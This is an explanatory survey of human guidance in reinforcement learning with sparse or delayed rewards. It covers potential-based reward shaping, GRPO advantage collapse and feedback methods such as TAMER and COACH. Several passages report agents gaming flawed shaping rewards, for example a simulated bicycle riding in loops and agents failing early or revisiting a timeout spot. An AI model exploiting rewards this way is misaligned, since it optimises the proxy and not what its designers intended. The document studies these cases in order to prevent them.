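# Human guidance in reinforcement learning with sparse or delayed rewards: feedback, demonstrations and baseline policies

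## Sparse rewards, delayed rewards and what a human can add

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and now and then it receives a number, the reward, that measures success at the task. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. This works well when rewards come often and soon after the actions that earned them, but in many tasks they don't. A proof checker accepts or rejects a finished proof and gives no credit for partial progress, and a game of chess has one result after perhaps eighty moves. A reward is sparse if it is zero on almost all steps or attempts, and delayed if it arrives many steps after the actions that earned it. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, still counts both among the central obstacles to efficient learning.

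An agent learning from sparse or delayed rewards can face two problems. The first is exploration, which means finding reward by trying actions with unknown results; the agent may never try anything that earns one. The second is credit assignment, which means working out which of many earlier actions caused a reward. People can help by judging the agent's behaviour, showing it a solution, giving it a policy to start from or taking over when it goes wrong, but each kind of help usually helps much more with one problem than with the other.

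### States, values and advantages

At each step the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and finds itself in a new state. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which it chooses: usually a neural network that turns a state into a probability for each available action. One attempt at the task under a policy is a rollout. The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there on, with later ones counting for less:

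$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward 20 steps away keeps 82% of its weight and a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1%, so $\gamma$ limits how long a delay the agent can take into account.

Returns vary from one rollout to the next, so the algorithms work with averages. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions:

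- The value of a state is the average return from it under the policy: $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$.
- The Q-value is the average return if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows the policy afterwards: $Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$.
- The advantage is the difference, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$: how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

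The combination lock is a toy task that illustrates these quantities. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces it back at least to Koenig and Simmons. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a version in which the agent moves along a row of states with two actions in each. The right action leads to the next state, and the wrong one ends the attempt. Only the right action in the last state earns a reward. If the lock has 20 steps and a reward of 1, an agent that picks actions at random opens it on average once in $2^{20}$ attempts, or about 1.05 million, and a typical attempt ends after two steps.

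With $\gamma = 1$ and the same random policy, the last state's value and the right action's advantage there are both 1/2. In the first state, both are $2^{-20}$, a little under one millionth. The first choice matters as much as the last for opening the lock, but under random play it makes almost no difference to the average return.

### How agents learn

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly. The agent makes a batch of rollouts, and the update moves $\theta$ along the average of

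$$\sum_t \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is an estimate of the advantage. Actions that turned out better than average become more probable and the others less so. In an actor-critic method the policy is the actor, and a second network, the critic, learns to predict values, from which the method computes the advantages.

Q-learning estimates the Q-values of the best policy and acts by picking the action with the highest one. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ it moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards

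$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

This rule works no matter who chose the action $a$, so Q-learning is off-policy. It can learn from steps taken by an older version of the agent, another program or a person. Q-learning agents usually keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they sample repeatedly for training. The basic policy-gradient update is on-policy. It is valid only for rollouts from the current policy, so the agent must collect new ones as the policy changes.

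Behaviour cloning uses no reward. It trains the policy on a recording of someone doing the task, using supervised learning to predict that person's action in each state. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which researchers mounted cameras on a hiker, trained a network to predict the hiker's walking direction from the images, and used it to fly a drone down a forest trail.

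### Before the first success

Until a policy-gradient agent opens the lock for the first time, all its rewards are zero, and so are its returns and advantage estimates. The policy update multiplies each term by one of these zeros, so the policy stays the same even after half a million failures. A critic with random initial predictions can change the policy for a while, but those changes are noise.

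The gradient estimated from rollouts is zero, but the exact gradient, averaged over all possible rollouts, is positive and tiny. Raising the probability of the right first action from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the chance of success from 0.95 to 1.14 in a million. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that, in a similar chain with four actions per state, the gradient and many of the higher derivatives shrink exponentially with the length of the chain while the policy picks the advancing action less than a quarter of the time, so even computing them exactly would hardly help.

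Language models run into the same wall. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training them to reason, has no critic. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. One right answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about +3.9, and each wrong one about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every $r_i$ equals $\mu$ and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all are right. GRPO thus learns only from problems at the edge of what the model can already do, a consequence that *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as a natural curriculum.

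The more skilled the model, the less likely it is that every answer in a group fails, and the probability falls steeply. If each answer succeeds with probability $p$, all $K$ answers fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. For groups of 16, *I-SDPO* (2026) gives a failure probability of 18.5% when $p$ is 0.1 and 0.33% when $p$ is 0.3. With the lock's odds of success, about one group in 65,000 would contain a success.

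*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28% to 45% of training batches gave no gradient in models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters trained on mathematics problems. Across 245 training configurations, the share of such batches early in the run accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy, though harder problems would on their own raise that share and lower accuracy. The count also includes groups in which every answer was right, so it overstates the exploration problem. The paper's remedy mixes invented reward values into the group's mean and standard deviation, and it raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points. When every answer in a group is wrong, however, this gives them all the same negative advantage, so the model learns to avoid those answers but gets no information about what to try instead.

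Some algorithms can solve the lock quickly. An agent that recorded which action had ended an attempt, and never repeated it in that state, would need at most 21 attempts. Algorithms that keep this kind of record have existed for decades, and *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* points out that they solve such chains in a number of attempts that grows only polynomially with the length. Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, ran three neural-network agents on "deep sea", a close relative of the lock, with up to 50 steps and 10,000 attempts. Only Bootstrapped DQN, which was designed for exploration, handled the longer versions. But keeping records of this kind helps only if the agent can recognise a state when it meets it again. In a video game seen as raw pixels, or in a long written proof, it seldom meets exactly the same state twice.

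### After the first success

Suppose a Q-learning agent, with all its estimates at zero, opens the lock by luck. The reward changes only the Q-value of the right action in the last state, which becomes 1 if the learning rate is 1. The other 19 estimates stay at zero because, when the agent updated each one, the estimate for the following state was still zero. The 19th step gains value the next time the agent takes the right action there, the 18th the next time the agent takes the right action there after that, and so on back to the first step.

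If the agent learns only from live play and breaks ties at random, assigning credit through those updates takes about another million attempts, as many as finding the reward did. The agent must make 19 right choices in a row to update the 19th step, which takes $2^{19}$ attempts on average, then 18 in a row to update the 18th, and so on down.

A replay buffer removes most of that problem because the agent can reuse the stored success many times, but the order of the updates still matters. If the buffer held only those 20 steps and the agent drew them at random, it would need about 400 updates on average, because it has to draw the last step, then the 19th, then the 18th and so on, each with a chance of 1 in 20. Going through them backwards takes 20 updates. *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (Lee, Choi and Chung, 2018) gives a smaller example in which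 5 backward updates achieve what takes more than 40 random ones. The paper's neural-network version matched the average score of DQN, the standard deep Q-learning agent, on 49 Atari games with 5% of the experience. It needed a damping factor because networks give neighbouring states similar values and a backward sweep can accumulate overestimates. For tables of Q-values, *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) proves that where the best policy always succeeds, a single backward sweep over the first successful episode sets every Q-value along it exactly, regardless of the episode's length.

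### Which of the two is hard

In the lock, credit assignment is easy to fix but exploration is hard. The reverse would be true if only the first of the 20 choices counted and the result appeared after the last. Random play would win half the time, so exploration would not be a problem. But each win would follow 20 actions, 19 of them irrelevant, and most methods give the most recent actions more credit. The "umbrella length" test from Osband and colleagues has this form, with up to 100 steps after the first decision.

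Atari games show the same contrast. In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) treat Skiing as the typical credit-assignment problem, because the score comes only at the bottom of the slope and includes a five-second penalty for every missed gate. Every run gets a score, but it doesn't show which turn was bad. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need to take hundreds of actions before it receives any positive reward. Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games without demonstrations, so human help competes with purely algorithmic solutions to both problems. The agent used a bonus for unfamiliar situations to drive exploration, and adjustable discounting and training on longer stretches of play to help with credit assignment.

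Pignatelli and colleagues criticize the literature for often conflating sparse and delayed rewards. Their rough diagnosis is that if an agent's experience contains enough successes and it still does not improve, the problem is credit assignment. It is an open question how many successes are enough.

### What a person can supply

| Form of help | Effect on exploration | Effect on credit assignment |
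|---|---|---|
| Judgement of behaviour just seen (evaluative feedback) | Indirect: praise can only follow what the agent already does | Strong: the verdict comes right after the action |
| Comparison of two attempts | Some: one failure can rank above another | Weak when the attempts are long |
| Demonstration | Strong: a success without a search | Strong with behaviour cloning, little if it only goes into a replay buffer |
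| Baseline policy | Strong if it sometimes succeeds | Little |
| Intervention | Strong around the mistake: the person carries the agent past it | Some: the moment of takeover hints at where the error was |

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes corrections, which start from a particular piece of the agent's behaviour, from demonstrations, which do not depend on anything the agent has done. This distinction explains much of the middle column. Judgements, comparisons and interventions also depend on the agent's behaviour. If the agent never gets past the third step of the lock, a person watching can comment only on those three steps. A demonstration covers all 20, so the agent does not have to discover the right actions for itself, which Mu and Su (2023) name as the key benefit of demonstrations in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations*.

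Demonstrations require somebody who can do the task. Zhang and colleagues compare a person who gives feedback to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete without being able to match the athlete's performance. The learner has to combine this person's judgements with the task reward or use them in its place, a choice that demonstrations in a replay buffer don't require. Adding judgements to the reward can change which policy is best, unless they take a special form built from potentials, which are numbers assigned to states.

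How a demonstration affects credit assignment depends on how the learner uses it. Behaviour cloning treats every recorded action as correct, so it doesn't try to work out which ones mattered. A Q-learning agent with the same demonstration in its replay buffer still has to propagate value back from the end of the episode, as it would with a successful episode of its own.

Even a poor baseline policy can solve the exploration problem. A policy that picks the right action 90% of the time at each step opens the lock in 12% of attempts, so 87% of GRPO groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success. At 70% per step, it opens the lock about once in 1,250 attempts, and roughly one group in 80 would contain a success to learn from.

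## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. To speed up learning, they added a reward for progress, and the agent learned to ride in a loop to keep collecting it. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) cites the case as an example of a reasonable-looking reward that changes which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes how this happens more generally. If an agent is rewarded for entering some part of the task and not penalized for leaving, it gains more reward by going back repeatedly.

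A shaping reward $F$ is a reward the designer adds to the task reward $R$, so the agent trains on $R' = R + F$. The task reward still defines success, and the experimenter can test the finished policy on $R$ alone. Other methods discard $R$ and train on a substitute, such as a model of what people approve of. Bahrpeyma puts these methods in a separate category. The guarantee below doesn't cover them because it compares the best policy under $R'$ with the best policy under $R$.

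### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that avoids the bicycle's problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent for changes in it:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the agent gains the rise in potential when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses the same amount when it returns, so moving in a loop adds no net reward. Ng and his co-authors proved that adding such a reward never changes which policies are optimal, even if the potentials are completely wrong.

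The proof takes one line of algebra. Suppose an attempt passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has potential 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The same is true if the attempt never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, since $\gamma^N$ then shrinks to nothing. The agent has no influence on where it starts. Every policy therefore loses the same amount, and their ranking stays as it was.

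Starting the sum from a later state $s$ gives $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The Q-values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The state's value also shifts by this amount, so the advantages don't change.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also calls the potential form necessary, meaning that any shaping reward without this form makes a suboptimal policy look best in some task. A designer who knows nothing about the task therefore has no other safe choice. In a particular task, though, many other shaping rewards may do no harm. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, which is a larger set than the potential-based changes.

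### The combination lock with a potential

Let the potential of each state in the 20-step lock be the number of correct steps so far divided by 20, with $\gamma = 1$ and a potential of 0 wherever an attempt ends. After $k$ correct steps, the right action immediately earns a reward of $1/20$, and the wrong one earns $-k/20$. The last right action also earns a net $1/20$, because the agent receives the task reward of 1 and loses the $19/20$ it has accumulated from shaping.

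This makes the problem much easier for a Q-learning agent whose estimates all start at zero and whose learning rate is 1. The first time the agent takes a right action, that action's estimate becomes positive and the agent prefers it from then on. A wrong action gets a negative estimate, so the agent doesn't repeat it. The exception is the first state, where a wrong action carries no penalty and the agent keeps choosing at random until it picks the right one. On average, the agent opens the lock in 11.5 attempts, compared with about a million without shaping.

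An agent that learns only from the total reward of each attempt gets no such benefit. An attempt that fails after $k$ correct steps gains $k/20$ and then loses $k/20$, so its total is zero for every $k$. GRPO scores each attempt as a whole, so it would still compute advantages of zero for a group of failed attempts. The shaping helps Q-learning because each update uses the reward of a single step together with an estimate for the next state. An actor-critic method that computes advantages from single steps benefits in the same way.

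### Where an attempt ends

The requirement that final states have potential 0 is easy to miss. Suppose $\gamma$ were 0.8 and a failed attempt at the lock kept the potential it had reached. Failing early would then be the best policy, because an agent that took five correct steps and then a deliberately wrong one would get a discounted return of 0.066, compared with 0.014 for opening the lock.

Grześ gives a starker example, in which an agent chooses between two final states. The first gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no task reward and has a potential of 1,000. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are $100 + 10\gamma$ and $1000\gamma$, so the agent prefers the second state whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99. He had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but this fails because the same gap in potentials can occur one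 step earlier.

His solution is to set the potential to 0 wherever an attempt stops, including when a time limit cuts it off. A state can keep its ordinary potential in attempts that pass through it and continue. This rule is a problem for methods that score whole attempts, because a final potential of 0 gives near misses and early failures the same total. Any other final potential gives partial credit, but then the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

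### Changing potentials and advice about actions

The proof assumed a fixed potential for each state, but a designer may want to improve the potentials during training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if the shaping reward is

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t),$$

where each potential is the one in force when the agent arrived in that state. The terms still cancel, because the agent pays back on leaving a state exactly what it received on entering.

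A replay buffer complicates this because its stored steps include shaping rewards computed from older potentials. Some implementations recompute all the stored shaping rewards each time the potential changes. Bahrpeyma examines when the guarantee still holds with replay buffers, critics that learn from their own estimates, and reward normalisation. He considers it an open question how the speed of changes to the potential relates to the stability of learning.

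People often want to give advice about actions ("brake here") rather than rate states. Eric Wiewiora and colleagues extended the theory to potentials $\Phi(s,a)$ that depend on both, with

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a).$$

The learned Q-values are then too low by $\Phi(s,a)$, an amount that now differs between actions. The more strongly the adviser recommends an action, the more its learned value falls. The agent has to correct for this by choosing the action with the highest $Q'(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)$. Without this correction, the advice could push the agent away from the recommended actions.

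### Advice in any form

Most advice doesn't come as a potential. Someone watching an agent might simply award a point for each good move. Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert such points into potentials in 2015. Their agent learns $\Phi(s,a)$ during training as if it were a Q-value, with the negative of the adviser's reward as its reward. Once this estimate has settled, on average

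$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^{\text{expert}}(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s',a'),$$

and moving the terms around shows that the shaping reward $\gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$ equals the adviser's reward. They argued that if $\Phi$ started at zero everywhere, the agent could choose actions by their shaped Q-values without any correction.

Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found an error in this argument. The shaped Q-values are too low by the current estimate $\Phi_t$, but the original proof used the initial estimate $\Phi_0$, which is right only for the first step. They tested this on a two-by-two grid with an adviser who rewarded every move away from the goal. The 2015 method never settled on the best policy, even with more random exploration.

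Adding the current $\Phi_t$ to the Q-values restored the guarantee but removed the benefit of the advice. When the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent without advice. Good advice makes $\Phi$ more negative as training goes on. The correction uses the latest, most negative value, while the Q-values still reflect shaping rewards from earlier, less negative values, so the recommended actions look worse than they are.

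Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns one set of Q-values from the task reward and a separate $\Phi$ from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest

$$Q_t(s,a) - \xi_t\,\Phi_t(s,a).$$

The minus sign is needed because $\Phi$ adds up the negative of the advice. The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches 0, after which the advice no longer influences the agent's choices. With good advice, PIES learned faster than the unadvised agent in the small grid, a 20-by-20 grid and a pole-balancing task. It still found the best policy when the advice was bad.

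However, the experimenters tuned the rate of decay to the quality of the advice. In the small grid, they removed good advice over 50 episodes and bad advice over 5. Someone who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose the rate this way. The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because any influence on an agent's choices becomes harmless once it is gone, provided the agent has enough time left to recover.

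### A potential as a starting guess

Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for a Q-learning agent with a table of estimates, shaping with a fixed potential is the same as choosing different starting values. Take one agent that trains with shaping and starts with estimates of zero, and another that trains without shaping and starts with $\hat Q(s,a) = \Phi(s)$. Given the same experience, the first agent's estimates always equal the second's minus $\Phi(s)$. The error that drives its update is

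$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big[\hat Q(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big] - \big[\hat Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)\big] = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a') - \hat Q(s,a),$$

which is the second agent's error. Both agents also choose the same actions, provided that they choose by comparing the values of the actions in a state.

In the lock, the unshaped twin would start with an estimated value of $k/20$ for a state reached after $k$ correct steps. Its first correct action leads to a state with a higher estimate, so it learns something before it has seen any reward. A potential is therefore an initial estimate of each state's value, which experience then corrects.

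Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the equivalence fails when the potential changes during training, although the guarantee about the best policy still holds. A designer can set the initial values in a table one by one, but making an untrained neural network start with chosen values is much harder, so adding a shaping reward is often easier with networks.

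### Potentials from demonstrations

A demonstration shows which states lie on the way to success, so it can be used to set potentials. Tim Brys and colleagues (2015) gave a state a high potential if it resembled a state from the demonstration. The learner then has an incentive to go where the demonstrator went, but the best policy stays the same even if the demonstrator performed badly.

*D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) needs only one demonstration and no record of the demonstrator's actions. At each step, it gives the agent the next state of the demonstration as a goal, and the potential is the negative of the agent's distance from that goal. It also relabels stored experience so that a step that missed its goal counts as a step towards a state the agent did reach.

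The experimenters tested D-Shape on grids with sides of 10, 20 and 30 squares. The agent received a reward of -1 per step until it reached the far corner. The poor demonstrations stopped 2 to 12 steps away from the true goal. D-Shape reached the best possible return with every demonstration. With the optimal one, it learned faster than both plain Q-learning and the experimenters' adaptation of Brys's method to the grids.

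The most informative comparison was with an agent that received the distance to the demonstration directly as an extra reward, rather than through a potential. With a well-chosen weight, this agent also reached the best return, but more slowly. With a weight of 25 and a suboptimal demonstration, it moved away from the best return as training continued. Wang and colleagues also removed parts of D-Shape and found that most of the gain in speed came from the shaping and the rest from the relabelling. Empty grids favour this approach because a state's value there depends almost entirely on its distance to the goal. A wall between the agent and the goal would make the same potential misleading.

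*Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video* (Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman, 2020) applied shaping to a harder task, teaching a simulated two-legged body to run. The potential was higher the closer the runner's knees and feet were to those of a person running in a video. After 12 hours of training, the runner was twice as fast as an agent trained without shaping, and it was still faster after 24 hours.

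They then used a weak demonstrator, their own unshaped agent after 12 hours of training. The new agent matched it after 12 hours and ran more than twice as fast after 20, so the poor demonstration did no lasting damage. It also brought no clear benefit, since the unshaped agent had needed the same 12 hours to reach that level.

### How much faster, if at all

The theorem concerns which policy is best. It does not cover how long an agent takes to find that policy, or how good the agent's policy is if training stops early. One potential can make learning quick while another that also satisfies the theorem makes it impractical.

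How much time good guidance can save depends on the task. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) analysed an agent that has a rough guess at the value of each state, correct to within a known factor. The agent uses these guesses to scale its exploration bonuses and cap its value estimates, rather than to add a potential-based reward. If the cap shows that an action can't be as good as the best one, the agent soon stops taking it and never explores the states reachable only through it. They proved that how long learning takes then depends mainly on the number of states that the guesses don't rule out.

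In their simulations, the guesses helped a great deal in a maze where the agent started in the middle of a corridor and one whole side was useless. They helped much less in a single corridor, where all exploration led towards the goal anyway. The lock is like the single corridor. Shaping cuts a million random attempts to 11.5, but only because plain Q-learning explores so badly. An agent that remembers its mistakes needs 11 attempts on average without any guidance.

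How well shaping works also depends on the learner's initial value estimates. The true value of each state under the best policy seems the ideal potential, because the best action then earns exactly 0 at every step and every other action earns less. When Müller and Kudenko tried this potential on a 25-by-25 grid, Q-learning converged quickly if its estimates started at 0, but failed to converge within 100,000 steps if they started at 1 or −1. With estimates starting at 1, every action turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try them all, perhaps several times. Even a poor action turns out better than expected when the estimates start at −1, so the agent sticks with it.

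The scale of the potential can cause similar trouble. If the lock's potential were the number of correct steps, without the division by 20, the final right action would earn $1 - 19 = -18$. An agent whose estimates start at zero would then avoid that action until it had tried the wrong one and received $-19$. Discounting can also lead the shaping reward to penalize progress. With the original potential and $\gamma = 0.9$, the shaping reward for a right action after $k$ correct steps is $(0.9 - 0.1k)/20$, which is negative from the eleventh step on.

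Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state, chosen to fit the agent's starting value estimates and the usual reward per step. In a grid where only the goal gave a reward, only the matching constant led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. In a version with a penalty of 1 per step, some runs converged very quickly and others not at all. The constant lowered the potential of every non-final state by about 20, but final states had to stay at 0, so ending an episode anywhere added about 20 to the reward. Some agents learned to return to the place where the time limit had once cut them off and didn't find the best policy, even though shaping had in theory left it unchanged.

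### Shaping in larger systems

Robotics researchers mostly use shaping rewards without the potential form. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, compared the two approaches on a simulated humanoid robot that learned to run. They rewarded an upright body, a certain height and symmetrical legs, either directly or through changes in potential. The robot learned only slightly faster with potentials, but the results were far more consistent when the experimenters varied the reward weights from a tenth to ten times their tuned values. A large direct reward for staying upright was especially harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

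The theorem's exact guarantee doesn't apply to this experiment, because the experimenters set $\gamma$ to 1 in the shaping reward but kept it at 0.99 in the rest of the algorithm. They did this because discounting inside the shaping reward had made training unstable.

Potentials can also make feedback from a small, unreliable model usable. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) used a small vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to choose which picture in each pair showed a robot arm closer to the goal. They trained a potential on these choices and kept it below 0.9 so that reaching the goal, which gives a reward of 1, would always be worthwhile. They recomputed the shaping rewards in the replay buffer after every update.

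On five tasks where the judge was right 55% to 75% of the time, the arm learned faster with the potentials than with the task reward alone. Adding the learned judgements directly to the reward also helped on two of these tasks but interfered with learning on the other three. On two further tasks, the judge did no better than chance and the potentials helped only slightly. In a separate test with simulated judges, even a judge that was always wrong slowed the arm only at first. Agents trained with that judge later overtook those without shaping, perhaps because any consistent push makes exploration less aimless.

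This kind of shaping is harder in long episodes. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested several methods on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, using a bonus for unfamiliar situations in place of human advice. One method converts such a bonus to potential form by letting the agent collect it during the episode and subtracting it all at the end. Because of discounting, the final penalty has to be much larger than the sum it cancels. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode requires a penalty of about 23,000 on the last step. Agents trained this way never scored a point. Agents trained with PIES did well at first, but got worse as the bonus faded to zero by halfway through training, and never recovered.

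Forbes and colleagues propose a method with two critics, one for the task reward and one for the bonus. It changes the bonus only when the bonus would make an action look better than the policy's average although the task reward alone makes it worse, or the reverse. The total bonus can therefore depend on what the agent does, which no potential allows. This doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem, because the method uses knowledge of the particular task, namely the critics' estimates. All three versions of the method scored higher on average than the unmodified bonus, but the difference was statistically significant for only one. That version starts with the unmodified bonus, while the critics are still unreliable, and phases in the correction during training.

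## What a human's praise or criticism measures

A potential function assigns a value to each state, but a person watching an agent usually just presses a button for "good" or "bad". The algorithm has to turn that press into a change in behaviour, and the right change depends on what the person meant. "Good" might be a reward for the agent to collect, a prediction that the action will turn out well, a judgement that the agent did better than usual, or a statement that the action was correct. Between about 2000 and 2020, researchers built learning systems based on each of these interpretations. Zhang and colleagues report that, in tests with simulated trainers, success depended heavily on whether the feedback matched the interpretation built into the algorithm.

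### One press, four updates

Suppose an agent has taken nine correct steps in the combination lock and still chooses between the two actions at random. It chooses the correct one, and the person watching presses "good", which counts as $h = +1$. All estimates start at 0, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5.

The simplest reading adds the press to the task reward. Q-learning then makes the update

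$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + h + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

and the estimate for the right action rises to 0.5. The next time the agent takes the right action one step earlier, the $\gamma$ term passes part of that 0.5 back, although nobody praised the earlier action. The agent learns to go where praise comes.

TAMER, short for "training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement", treats the press as a complete verdict on the action, with the future already taken into account. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, train a model $\hat H(s,a)$ to predict the person's signal:

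$$\hat H(s,a) \leftarrow \hat H(s,a) + \alpha\big[h - \hat H(s,a)\big].$$

The agent chooses the action with the highest prediction. Here too the prediction rises to 0.5, but the update has no term for the next state, so the predictions for earlier actions don't rise.

In COACH, short for "convergent actor-critic by humans", the press takes the place of the advantage in the policy gradient. The method comes from MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, and its basic update is

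$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, h\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

If a single number $\theta$ sets the probability of the right action to $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the press raises $\theta$ from 0 to 0.25, which raises the probability from 50% to 56%. The agent has no critic network because the person's feedback replaces it.

Shane Griffith and colleagues proposed the remaining reading in 2013 under the name policy shaping. Their algorithm, Advise, treats each press as a label, "right" or "wrong", from someone who labels correctly with probability $C$. If $\Delta$ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action, the probability that the action is right is

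$$P_c(a) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

With $C = 0.8$, an action has an 80% probability of being right after one press of praise, 94% after two, and 50% after one press each of praise and criticism. The agent multiplies these probabilities by those from its own learning and rescales the products to sum to 1. If there are two actions, its own learning favors neither, and the only label is one press of praise, it takes the praised action 62% of the time. The agent doesn't use the labels to estimate the task reward.

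These readings overlap. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), Zhang, Torabi and colleagues class TAMER as learning a reward and Advise as learning from labels. Their 2021 survey groups TAMER with methods that learn a value and Advise with those that learn from a reward. Both descriptions fit TAMER because an agent with $\gamma = 0$ counts only the next reward, so an action's value equals its reward.

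The methods differ more clearly in practice when the person stops giving feedback. If feedback is treated as a reward, silence counts as a reward of zero, so the next correct action that gets no praise lowers the Q-value from 0.5 to 0.25. The other three methods make no update. This matters because people give less feedback as the agent improves. What silence means also depends on the trainers' instructions. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Thomas Cederborg and his co-workers told some trainers that the agent would take silence as approval and others that it would take it as criticism. To do well, the agent had to interpret silence the way its trainer had been told it would.

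### Matching a late press to an action

A trainer always presses the feedback button after the action being judged. In Tetris, Knox and Stone counted each placement of a piece as one action, and the agent took fewer than one action per second, so trainers could respond to each. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. The agent there acted about every 0.15 seconds, so a press could refer to any of several actions.

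TAMER deals with this by assuming a probability distribution $f$ for the person's delay. If an action started $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, its share of the credit is the probability that the delay falls between the two:

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx.$$

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. TAMER compares $h$ with the weighted sum of its predictions, $\sum_i c_i \hat H(s_i,a_i)$, and corrects the model in proportion to each action's share of the credit.

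How well the agent learns can depend on the assumed delay. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) gave TAMER a neural network and had people train it to play the Atari game Bowling. They tested one delay distribution with nearly all its weight below two seconds and another that spread its weight evenly up to four seconds. The even distribution worked better, probably because trainers tended to wait to see how many pins fell, so their feedback came two to four seconds after the throw. It gives actions that old more than half of the credit, compared with only about 1% under the narrower distribution.

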